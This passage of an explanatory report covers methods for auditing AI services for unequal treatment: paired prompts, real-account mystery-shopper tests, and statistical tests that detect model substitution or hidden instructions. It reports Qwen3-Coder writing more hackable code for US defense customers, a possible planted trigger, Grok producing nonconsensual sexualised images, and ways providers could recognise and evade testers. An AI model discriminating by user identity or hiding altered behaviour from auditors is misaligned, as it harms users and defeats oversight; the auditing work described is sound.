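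*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes an attempt to find the cause in another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The security company Hirundo had the model build the same web service for different customers, 190 times for each main customer. It then attacked the running apps with ready-made exploits, to avoid relying on a language model's opinion of the code. Apps for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely, in relative terms, to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment, and the gap disappeared.

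Hirundo's result is better evidence for a link with political training than further prompting could provide, although it concerns Qwen, not R1. It doesn't show whether the gap was intentional, because removing the model's political associations could also disable a deliberately planted trigger. The gap may also have disappeared partly by chance. For example, if half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, a 19% relative increase would bring the American rate to 59.5%, and a test with 190 apps per group would detect a gap of that size less than half the time. Hirundo also has a financial interest in the result, because it sells the treatment it tested.

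### Names, nationality and education

Testers can use the same method to look for ordinary discrimination. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) added a sentence about the user's age, gender and nationality to an otherwise fixed request, producing eight versions of each prompt. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) varied education, command of English and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 all did worse to some degree for users described as less educated or less fluent. Coming from outside the United States made much less difference among highly educated users.

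Such differences can arise without any plan to discriminate. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that training can favor the better ones. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested an openly available reward model by changing only the race or gender in a prompt and scoring the same answer under both versions. Answers scored higher under the white prompt than under the black one, by 0.331 points when they were written for white users and by 0.153 points when they were written for black users.

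The average of the two, about 0.24, is a general preference for white prompts. It may do little harm in training, which usually compares several answers to the same prompt, so a bonus they all share cancels out. The remaining 0.09 is a bonus for answers that the language model had written for that race. This bonus doesn't cancel out and could push a model toward giving different groups different answers. The corresponding bonus for gender was larger, about 0.15. However, the study measured scores, and a score gap doesn't show how much worse anyone's answers would become.

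Paired prompts also need to be checked for unintended differences. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a dataset of 9,450 prompts, arranged in 1,890 groups of five that should have differed only in the person's race. After removing the race term and correcting the grammar around it, the researchers found that the prompts in 1,729 of the groups (91%) still differed. A model could answer the prompts in such a group differently without responding to race.

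Even with perfectly matched prompts, a tester has to choose how to signal identity. The tester can write "I am Black," use a name that suggests it, or supply an earlier conversation that implies it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group produced different average results. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), explicit statements lowered accuracy for some identities, while names produced no significant differences between identities. Cues in the user's message also had a stronger effect than cues in the system prompt, although earlier work had found more bias with the system prompt. CrowdStrike put all of its contexts in the system prompt. Finding no difference with one cue in one position is therefore weak evidence about other cues and positions.

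### Stated identities and real accounts

A sentence about Tibet in a system prompt is only a claim, so testing with it shows only how the weights respond to those words. If a provider singled out Tibetan users by IP address or phone number, only tests with real accounts would reveal it. A test could also find a difference that affects few real users, because a model may react strongly to a phrase that hardly any of them would write. CrowdStrike's contexts are fairly realistic, since companies that build coding tools often describe themselves in the system prompt.

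R1 was also unusually easy to test because DeepSeek had published the weights. CrowdStrike could run the model itself, so DeepSeek had no opportunity to recognize the tester or change the model partway through. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiment on the same weights. The results do not necessarily apply to DeepSeek's own app and API, which CrowdStrike avoided because they may add filters or instructions. On a closed service, the provider could very easily spot thousands of requests that open with the same sentence and differ only in the customer's name.

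## Mystery-shopper tests with real accounts

A tester needs a mystery-shopper audit to find out whether a provider singles out users by account, payment card or internet connection. In this kind of audit, people or accounts pose as ordinary customers, and the tester compares what they receive.

### From paired applicants to scripted accounts

*AI Auditing*, a university lecture by Head and Metaxa, traces mystery-shopper testing to the 1940s, when activists began visiting housing providers to see whether they treated people of color equally. Later, teams of white, black and immigrant testers applied in person for the same homes and jobs.

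Two actors always differ in more than the trait being tested, and knowing the purpose of the test may change how they behave. Written applications largely solve these problems, because a researcher can make two résumés identical except for the name. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan applied to 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names.

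These studies measured decisions by people. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney applied the same idea to software and found that Google's ads were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when someone searched for a black-sounding name. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms, including the sock-puppet audit, which uses fictitious accounts, often run by a script, and the crowdsourced audit, which uses a panel of real users. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020) applied the housing test online, using sock puppets with browsing profiles that matched particular demographic groups.

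### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Scripted accounts give the tester the most control. The tester can open 20 accounts on the same day with the same settings, then change only the country, device, payment card or question history. Account age can't be changed this way, because the tester would have to open the older accounts years before the test.

Volunteers bring old accounts, real cards and real histories, but a volunteer in Lagos will differ from one in London in device, subscription plan and stored memory as well as in country. The researcher can record those differences and adjust for them statistically, but can't remove them. Hired testers and reporters are also real people in real places, though they often use fresh accounts.

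The wording, app version and time must stay the same, or at least not change along with whatever the tester is varying. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) shows how a change over time can look like different treatment. The study tested whether Google's AI summaries treated election skeptics differently by comparing a signed-out browser with a Google account that had a history of reading election-skeptic material. Partway through, on about February 2, Google began replacing its written summaries on elections with bare lists of links. Answers in the signed-out browser averaged 224.5 words before the change, while all 79 answers to the skeptic's account came after it and contained nine words each.

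The gap does not show that Google gives skeptics less information, because many signed-out searches also returned nine words after the change. States United rightly refused to attribute the gap to the account. Alternating between the two conditions within each hour would have prevented the problem.

The number of accounts matters as well as the number of answers. Companies often assign whole accounts at random to product experiments. If half of all accounts are in an experiment, a tester with one British and one American account will find that only one of them is in it half the time. A thousand answers from each account will then show a difference that has nothing to do with country. So the tester has to treat all of one account's answers as a single observation.

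This method needs at least four accounts per country to produce a significant result at the usual 5% threshold, however many questions the tester asks. Suppose a tester has k British and k American accounts, and every British account gets worse treatment than every American one. If country makes no difference, the chance of such a clean split in either direction is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose k accounts from 2k. That is 2/20, or 10%, with three accounts per country, and 2/70, or about 3%, with four.

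### The same questions through the app and the API

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), presented at a 2026 workshop on internet freedom, compared the answers Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 gave through the API and the website. One researcher in California sent each model 100 sensitive statements about religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and crime, once each way, within a single week of October 2025. The team then judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or hedged, and had two language models do the same.

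| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the websites are consistently stricter, which rests on all three judges leaning that way. If the website and the API were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 among the pairs that differ would arise by chance about one time in eight. The researchers' own counts are even closer to an even split. Only Claude's counts are hard to explain by chance, and Claude agreed with the humans just 14% of the time on ChatGPT's answers. A separate classifier, which labeled each answer on its own, marked Gemini's API answers as moderated more often than the website's (89% against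 78%).

Answer length is better evidence that the website and the API differ, because no judge had to interpret it. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were a third longer through the API. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The study does not isolate the effect of a user's identity, because the same person asked every question from the same place. It compares products, and that comparison is slightly flawed because the API received the sentence "You are an expert at responding to statements" as a system prompt, while the websites received it as part of the message.

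### Grok's restrictions in different countries

In January 2026, the social network X announced new limits after an outcry over sexualized pictures of real people made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Some limits applied everywhere, while others depended on location. The broadcaster DW reported that X said it would block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal." This declared condition is vague because X did not name the jurisdictions.

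Nine reporters ran a test of this kind on Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes their method most fully. The reporters, in the United States and Britain, uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person pictured had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

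Reuters said it could not tell whether the drop from 82% to 67% came from a change in the model, a change of policy or randomness. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so the drop is only weak evidence that xAI had tightened something.

The test shows that Grok still made such images after the announcement. The published figures combine the American and British requests, so they can't show whether the restrictions worked differently in the two countries. One London reporter got altered pictures of a colleague. That would disprove a claim that the block always works in Britain, if X counts Britain among its unnamed jurisdictions and the reporter used a version of Grok that the block covers.

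The reporters' 98 requests would have been enough for a proper test of the location rule. If an American account succeeds 82% of the time and a working block halves that rate, about 18 independent requests in each country give an 80% chance of detecting the block. But the reporters would have had to send the same photographs with the same words from both countries at about the same time, using several accounts in each. Adding British accounts that connect through an American server would show whether X applies the rule by the account's country or by the connection's location.

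Unfulfilled requests are harder to interpret than fulfilled ones. Of the 24 requests that Grok did not fulfill, only seven produced a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases it returned nothing, gave a generic error or drew a different person. A tester who sees an error message in London can't know whether it came from a legal block, an ordinary safety filter or an overloaded server.

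### Election answers in ten states and two languages

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism, ran a larger audit in June 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), it asked six models 20 questions for each of ten American states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions on topics such as registration or mail ballots, and the other five repeated disputed or misleading claims. The researchers wrote full correct answers to the ordinary questions in advance, using official sources, and seven analysts graded the responses against them.

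On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Outdated or plainly wrong answers made up 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones. With 900 answers in each language, sampling error can't explain the overall gap. All six models did worse in Spanish, although the smallest drop, from 89.3% to 82% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could by itself be chance. On the misleading claims, results were about the same in both languages.

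The language comparison isolates an identity signal, because the state, question and model stay the same within each pair. But the signal is in the text itself, so this part of the audit resembles a paired-prompt test more than a mystery-shopper test. The graders could see which language they were reading, so to guard against uneven grading they rechecked 300 responses, choosing questions where the English and Spanish grades differed most. Every developer's model did worse in Spanish, which suggests a common cause, such as a shortage of up-to-date Spanish material on local election rules, more than a policy at any one company.

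The comparison between states does not isolate the effect of a user's location, because the question always changed along with the location. The researchers set each request's location to the state in question. Eight of the 15 ordinary questions were specific to one state, and the correct answers to the other seven also differed between states. To learn whether a model treats an Arizonan differently from an Ohioan, a tester would have to ask the same Arizona question from both states.

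Most of the audit also involved no accounts. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the models through an API, with no login, memory or history. The exception was Meta's chatbot, which had no comparable API, so analysts created clean accounts, masked their location with a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another place) and typed in 400 prompts by hand. The researchers warn that Meta's results are therefore not directly comparable with the others, and that voters using an app may see different answers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a built-in source of official voting information that ChatGPT had by October, which an API test in June could not have covered.

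Each prompt ran only once. That is tolerable for comparing languages over hundreds of questions, but it says little about any single answer.

### Instacart's volunteer shoppers

A study of grocery prices, *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), came much closer to a full test of real accounts. Groundwork Collaborative produced it with Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers joined video calls and opened the delivery service Instacart on their own devices. Guided by researchers, they all put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their carts and took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. Five such tests involved 437 people, and 193 of their submissions were complete enough to use.

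Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

Shoppers also fell into groups. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all of them belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Screenshots taken a few minutes apart or a few stray errors could not produce that pattern. In one of the five tests, the participants sat together in a conference room, so their locations could not explain the price differences. The results looked the same as in the other tests.

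Groundwork Collaborative checked whether Instacart's prices varied by shoppers' age, race, gender, income and, where it had the data, previous use of Instacart. It found only small differences that were not statistically meaningful. Instacart said it assigned customers to its price tests at random and used no personal data. In *Same Cart Different Price*, a talk to a United Nations working group, Gardner and Gedye (2026) objected that the company's patents describe grouping customers by purchase history, age and income. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open.

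The data fit Instacart's explanation but don't prove it, because the volunteers were not a representative sample and prices could have depended on something the survey never asked about. Only Instacart has the records of how it assigned the groups, which would settle the question. Even random assignment gives people different answers to the same request, so the panel showed unequal treatment but not discrimination against any group.

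The study also led Instacart to stop the price tests in December (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). According to Consumer Reports (2025), Instacart would continue testing discounts and promotions, and New York's attorney general planned to investigate.

A panel of chatbot users would face a harder task, because one screenshot records a price, while estimating a refusal rate takes many requests. Suppose a provider normally refuses 5% of some set of requests but refuses 20% for one targeted person among 193 volunteers. If each volunteer sends ten requests, the targeted person has a 62% chance of getting at least two refusals, but about 17 of the other 192 will too. The researchers would have to retest everyone with at least two refusals, using fresh questions, to find the targeted person. They should also expect to lose many volunteers,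 since even the supervised price exercise with screenshots lost more than half of its participants.

### Greyball and the recognition of testers

Instacart apparently did not try to hide its price groups from the volunteers, but Uber, the ride-hailing company, worked hard to hide its drivers from inspectors. *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (The New York Times, 2017) revealed a program called Greyball, which Uber had used since 2014 in cities where its service was banned or in dispute.

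Portland, Oregon, sent inspectors to pose as riders and catch drivers working without permission. Uber used a dozen or so clues to identify accounts that probably belonged to officials, including where people opened the app, what kind of phone they had and which institution had issued their payment card. It then gave those accounts a false version of the app, with nonexistent cars on the map, or told them that no cars were available. Buying extra phones did not reliably help the inspectors, because Uber's staff had looked up which cheap models officials were likely to buy.

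The city's transportation bureau investigated after the newspaper's report, as its director describes in *Transportation Network Companies* (Treat, 2017). It found that Uber had blocked 17 rider accounts in Portland in December 2014, 16 of which belonged to government officials (Fortune, 2017). If that count is complete, Uber blocked at most one account by mistake. Uber denied 29 ride requests from those officials.

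Uber defended the program as a way to deny service to people who broke its terms, including competitors and those who might attack drivers. Employees told The New York Times that it had grown partly out of real safety concerns in France, India and Kenya. DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool* reported that Uber prohibited the use of Greyball against local regulators days after the story appeared. AI companies also have good reasons to build systems that recognize hackers and fraudsters, and those systems could recognize an auditor too.

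The inspectors could have caught this by standing next to ordinary riders and comparing screens, which would have shown that only officials were failing to get a car. An AI tester can make the same comparison by using one group of plainly academic accounts and another that doesn't look like testers, so that "looks like a tester" is the identity signal. If the academic accounts get better answers, the provider is probably treating testers differently. The comparison fails if the provider recognizes both groups as testers. Uber kept its practice secret for about three years, until four current and former employees talked and supplied documents.

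### How providers link accounts

AI companies can already connect accounts that are meant to look unrelated. When Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers, it used IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and the timing of traffic, along with tips from other companies that had seen the same actors. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. Anthropic says the metadata pointed to individual researchers at DeepSeek and individual senior staff at Moonshot.

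This is a company's own report of its successes, and it doesn't include the number of accounts that escaped notice. Even the smallest of the three campaigns involved over 150,000 exchanges, about 60 times as many as the whole election audit. A much smaller test, with 20 accounts and a few hundred questions, might well pass unnoticed.

However, the controls that make the comparison fair also make the test accounts easier to link. A controlled test calls for every account to send the same wording at the same time, and Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts partly because they showed identical patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI developers, so once one company has identified a tester, the next may already know about them.

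### Long-standing accounts of real volunteers

Auditors could ask real customers to help instead of creating fictitious accounts. A volunteer who has used ChatGPT for three years has their own card, home connection and device, along with hundreds of conversations about recipes and tax forms, so nothing in the account points to an auditor. A provider that wanted to exempt testers from unequal treatment would have no list of suspicious accounts to work from.

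The company could still recognize the questions. If 200 people send the same unusual 40-word prompt within an hour, their ordinary chat histories won't disguise the test. The company might also hear about the study beforehand, since recruiting hundreds of volunteers is rarely secret. Groundwork Collaborative recruited some of its shoppers through Consumer Reports' social media channels, where any Instacart employee could have signed up.

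Researchers can reduce this risk by writing many versions of each question, assigning them to volunteers at random, and having each volunteer ask at a random time over several weeks. This variation adds noise to the comparison without favoring either group. The study then needs more volunteers for the same statistical power, but the traffic looks much more like ordinary use. Researchers can also collect conversations that volunteers had before the study existed. The provider could not have prepared for those, although few volunteers will have asked quite the same thing.

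Old accounts also have stored memory, which may affect the model's answers. If each volunteer asks every question twice, once with memory on and once with it off, the researchers can at least estimate how much of the variation comes from memory.

Testing with real people's accounts works well against a provider that recognizes testers by their accounts, but poorly against one that recognizes test questions. Researchers can also recruit from the groups they suspect a provider of targeting, such as journalists, exiles or a competitor's engineers. A fictitious account may lack whatever signal the provider uses to identify these people.

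A provider that recognizes a test has every reason to treat the test accounts alike. A difference found by a panel is therefore credible even if the provider knew about the panel, but a finding of no difference is credible only to the extent that the provider did not know.

### Terms of service, account bans and the law

Providers' defenses against fraud also obstruct honest testers. When Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate their website queries, the service blocked the script, so they entered all 200 prompts by hand. Manual entry is too slow for a test with tens of thousands of accounts.

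Identity checks are a bigger obstacle, because a fictitious person has no identity documents to submit. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. University researchers would naturally use the same routes. A researcher who passes the check also reveals to the company that the account belongs to a researcher, so it can't be used for a secret test.

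Testing across borders can break a provider's rules. For example, comparing a Chinese customer of Claude with an American one requires evading Anthropic's regional restriction, as the distillers did. A provider may respond to any breach by closing the account. Losing a scripted account matters little, but a volunteer could lose years of stored work or a tool needed for a job, so researchers should explain that risk before anyone agrees to take part.

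In the United States, testers long worried that breaking a website's terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Sandvig and other researchers sued the government over this in 2016 because they wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring sites. A federal court in Washington concluded in 2020 that such breaches would not violate the act. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, but left open whether breaking contractual limits can ever violate it. Neither decision stops a company from suing for breach of contract or banning the tester.

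Some tests are legally risky because of what the testers must request. In Britain, people can be prosecuted for creating sexualized images of someone without consent. The reporters who tested Grok used photographs of themselves and each other, and they did not request full nudity or explicit acts, which American law might have covered. That was sensible, but it left the most clearly illegal requests untested, and a legal block should stop those first.

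To protect testers, a group of AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre asked AI companies in 2024 to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Other proposals would require companies to help testers. *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) examines what social media companies would have to open to outside auditors under the European Union's Digital Services Act and an American bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. It argues that auditing at scale needs the platform's support because existing outside methods are limited and don't carry over well from one platform to another.

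Help from the company undermines a mystery-shopper test, because a company that supports an audit knows who the auditor is. A promise to protect only researchers who register first has the same problem. To see what ordinary customers see, a tester needs protection that applies without advance notice, so that the company learns about the test only when it reads the results.

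## Statistical comparison of the answers two accounts receive

A tester who has collected answers from two accounts must decide whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. Counting refusals or insecure programs works only if the tester knows in advance what to count. A provider could make one account's answers vaguer, or send its requests to a cheaper model, without changing the refusal rate. Some two-sample tests compare whole texts, so they can detect changes the tester didn't think to count. Researchers developed these tests to catch companies that advertise one model and serve another, but the same mathematics works for two accounts.

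### The two-sample problem

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked whether companies that host Meta's open Llama models serve the weights Meta published. A host can save money through quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. It can also train the model further, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as its own. All of these change the distribution of answers, and hosts often don't announce them.

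The tester picks a set of prompts and collects answers from the API and from a reference model, in this case a copy of Llama that the researchers ran themselves. The null hypothesis is that the reference model's distribution of answers, P, is the same as the API's, Q, for every prompt.

The number of possible answers makes the comparison difficult. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token answers. A few hundred samples may contain no exact repeats, which would make it useless to compare how often each answer occurs.

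### Maximum mean discrepancy and the string kernel

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the basis of a test by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, gets around this by measuring how similar the answers are. It relies on a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two answers. In the squared form that Gao and colleagues use, the MMD for one prompt is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

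where y and y′ are independent answers from P, z and z′ are independent answers from Q, and E means the average. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If they differ in a way the kernel can register, answers resemble others from their own source more than they resemble answers from the other source, and the MMD is positive. With ten answers per prompt from each source, the tester estimates the averages from 45 pairs within each source and 100 pairs between them, then averages the result over all prompts.

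Gao and colleagues had the most success with a kernel based on Hamming distance. The kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose every answer is a single word, "yes" or "no", and the first account gets "yes" 80% of the time and the second 60%. Two answers to the first account match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers to the second match with probability 0.52, and an answer to the first matches an answer to the second with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

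This kernel can miss differences because it compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores how tokens combine. For example, one account might get "A: 10 mg" half the time and "B: 50 mg" the other half, while another gets "A: 50 mg" and "B: 10 mg" equally often. Every position has the same mix of characters for both accounts, so the MMD is zero, even though one account is getting the two drugs' doses swapped. Gao and colleagues also tried kernels that can detect any difference given enough data, such as one that counts shared strings of every length, but these had less power with small samples.

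A tester can also choose a kernel that depends on only one property of the answers. If that property is whether a program passes a security scan, the test compares two failure rates, as in CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek. Such a test may ignore harmless differences in wording, but it also misses any difference unrelated to security.

### The permutation test

An estimated MMD is almost never exactly zero, even for two identical sources, so the tester needs to know how large it can get by chance. A permutation test finds out by shuffling the labels:

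1. Compute the MMD between the two real sets of answers.
2. For each prompt, mix the answers from both accounts and deal them at random into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between the shuffled sets.
4. Repeat the shuffle, say, 1,000 times, and find the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one.

That share is the p-value. If the two accounts get answers from the same distribution, the real labels are interchangeable with shuffled ones, so the real MMD will land among the top 5% of shuffles only about 5% of the time. The procedure needs no knowledge of the model, so it suits closed services. It assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if the provider treated the accounts alike, and careless data collection can easily break that assumption.

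### Results for Llama providers in 2024

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, at a 5% false-alarm rate. It used only 250 answers from each source, ten for each of 25 prompts from Wikipedia. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

The researchers measured that median on tokens, but APIs often return only plain text, and comparing texts character by character is harder. For one Llama model, the test then detected 8-bit weights only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. It still caught 4-bit weights every time, as well as every swap to a model from outside the Llama family.

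Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Answers from Perplexity's version of the smallest model differed about as much from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo is another company's model.

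A cheaper model, an undocumented setting or a bug could each cause a flag, and the test does not distinguish between them. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said that no provider had seen the results before publication. The audit is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of what these companies serve now.

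### Newer tests and their reference models

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test meant to be harder for providers to recognize. MMD needs at least two answers to each prompt from each source, and a provider might notice the repeated prompts. The rank-based test sends each prompt to the API only once. The tester generates 100 answers to that prompt with a local copy of the model, scores these and the API's answer by how unlikely their tokens are under the local copy, and finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should be evenly spread. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

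Zhu and colleagues compared methods by averaging each one's power over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. When the substitute was a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma, the rank-based test scored 0.39 and MMD 0.21. Neither reliably detected 8-bit versions. Both were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt meant to remove a model's safety limits: the rank-based test scored 0.86 to 0.90 and MMD 0.75 to 0.82.

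*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, allows for honest companies choosing different settings. It measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, fits a single temperature to the whole batch to cancel any overall shift, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations less likely than expected. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, whereas diverting some requests to another model produces a few very odd ones.

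The developers set the alarm threshold by running the procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the highest result. This kept false alarms low on all 26 honest endpoints. With 400 requests, the procedure's power against a provider that diverted 10% of traffic was at least 0.70 in 14 of 16 settings. When the developers calibrated MMD and the rank-based test over the same configurations, neither had any power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. MMD received only two answers per prompt in the main comparison, but it did no better with ten in a separate check.

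The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* both need the claimed model's weights. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, first released in May 2026) needs only access to the official API. It uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Every good model knows the common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones are unstable. For some facts in between, one model consistently gives the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one.

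The tester collects a few hundred such questions and asks the official model again to measure how often its answers change. The suspect service fails if its answers differ from the stored ones significantly more often than the official model's do. The method detected all 155 substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Even for GPT-6 Astra, an audit cost about $0.67 after the initial setup. In simulations where a provider diverted only some requests, the diverted share had to reach 15% to 55%, depending on the two models, for a 95% chance of detection.

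### Hidden instructions and the choice of test

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's choices between equivalent tools, such as three email services, and ignores the text of its answers. An MMD permutation test on those choices distinguished all 36 pairs of nine closed OpenAI models and correctly detected no difference when comparing each model with itself.

*AgentProv* is designed to allow for added system prompts because many companies use their own. When the model was genuine but had an extra system prompt, Model Equality Testing still flagged it 67% of the time and the rank-based test 53%, compared with 7% for *AgentProv*. Fang and colleagues also count such flags as false alarms, and Model Equality Testing raised them in 29 of their 30 trials with varied system prompts and settings.

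Those are mistakes if the goal is only to learn which weights a company is running, but a test comparing two accounts should detect an instruction that only one of them receives. A provider could tell the model to give one customer weaker code without changing its answers about boiling points or preferred email services. The knowledge questions could well expose a switch like OpenAI's from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, but they would probably miss a hostile system prompt. Comparing the full text of answers on the suspected topic is more likely to catch one.

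### Two accounts on a closed service

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run a trusted copy of their closed models, so a tester has to use one account's answers as the reference for the other's. MMD works unchanged because it takes only two sets of answers as input. The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* do not work as designed without a trusted copy. A tester could score both accounts' answers with an open model and compare the scores, but this would probably be less sensitive than scoring them with the closed model's own weights.

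Comparing two accounts can show that the provider treats them differently, but not which one gets normal treatment. It also can't reveal mistreatment that affects both in the same way. Adding several ordinary accounts to the comparison helps with both problems.

The tester should interleave the two accounts' requests so that an update partway through the test doesn't look like unequal treatment. Each prompt goes out from both accounts within seconds, in random order and in a new conversation. The tester can then run a stricter permutation test that swaps labels only within each pair of requests sent together. Fang and colleagues similarly shuffle labels only within small batches of matching requests when they test for partial substitution.

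Comparing the text of the answers also requires both accounts to send identical prompts, so it suits tests of signals outside the prompt, such as the payment card or IP address. If the accounts write in different languages, the tester has to compare a property of the answers instead, such as their accuracy.

### Innocent causes of a difference

A service with no policy of treating users differently can still fail this test for several reasons:

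- **Version rollouts.** A company may move accounts to a new version over several days. Interleaving protects against an update that reaches both accounts at once, but not against one that reaches them on different days.
- **A/B tests.** The two accounts may be in different product experiments, sometimes for months.
- **Hardware and software.** Different chips and server programs round numbers differently. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at settings meant to remove randomness, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models.
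- **Batching.** Answers can change with the load on the server.
- **Formatting.** Zhu and colleagues found that MMD flagged one honest-looking service every time because it dropped the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%.

Zhu and colleagues also ran identical models on two types of Nvidia chip. The MMD test flagged a difference in 8% to 14% of trials, depending on the model, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. A provider that serves Europe and America from different hardware could produce a similar excess of false alarms.

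The simplest way to calibrate is to compare an account with itself. The tester sends every prompt twice from the same account, on the same schedule as the real test, and runs the whole analysis on the two sets of answers. If the analysis finds a difference much more often than 5% of the time, the collection or the threshold is faulty.

To measure the effect of A/B tests, the tester needs several accounts that are alike in every known respect, because two halves of one account's answers come from the same test condition. Ten such accounts give 45 pairs, and the maximum mean discrepancies (MMDs) between them show how much ordinary accounts differ. If a suspected target is treated differently, its distance from the ordinary accounts should exceed that range. When comparing two groups, the tester should shuffle whole accounts between them, rather than individual answers.

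Technical data returned with the answers can help explain a difference between them. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, found undisclosed model substitutions among ten commercial resellers. They recorded the "system_fingerprint" field, which typically changes when the underlying model does, and the number of tokens the service had reused from its cache, which drops after a switch. If the fingerprint changes for one account on Wednesday and for the other on Friday, the tester can exclude the answers from the days between. But a dishonest provider could falsify both.

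Allowing for innocent causes makes a test less sensitive. When *API-TAIL* left out settings that discourage repetition, its test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time in one setup. Including those settings solved the problem. But a provider could use any configuration that a tester accepts as innocent to treat someone worse without raising an alarm.

### Dilution

A provider that alters only some of an account's answers is much harder to catch. If it alters a share e of the answers, and the altered answers have distribution R, the account receives answers from the mixture (1 − e)P + eR. The distance between the two accounts' average features is then e times what it would be if the provider altered every answer, and the squared distance that Gao and colleagues call MMD is e² times what it would be.

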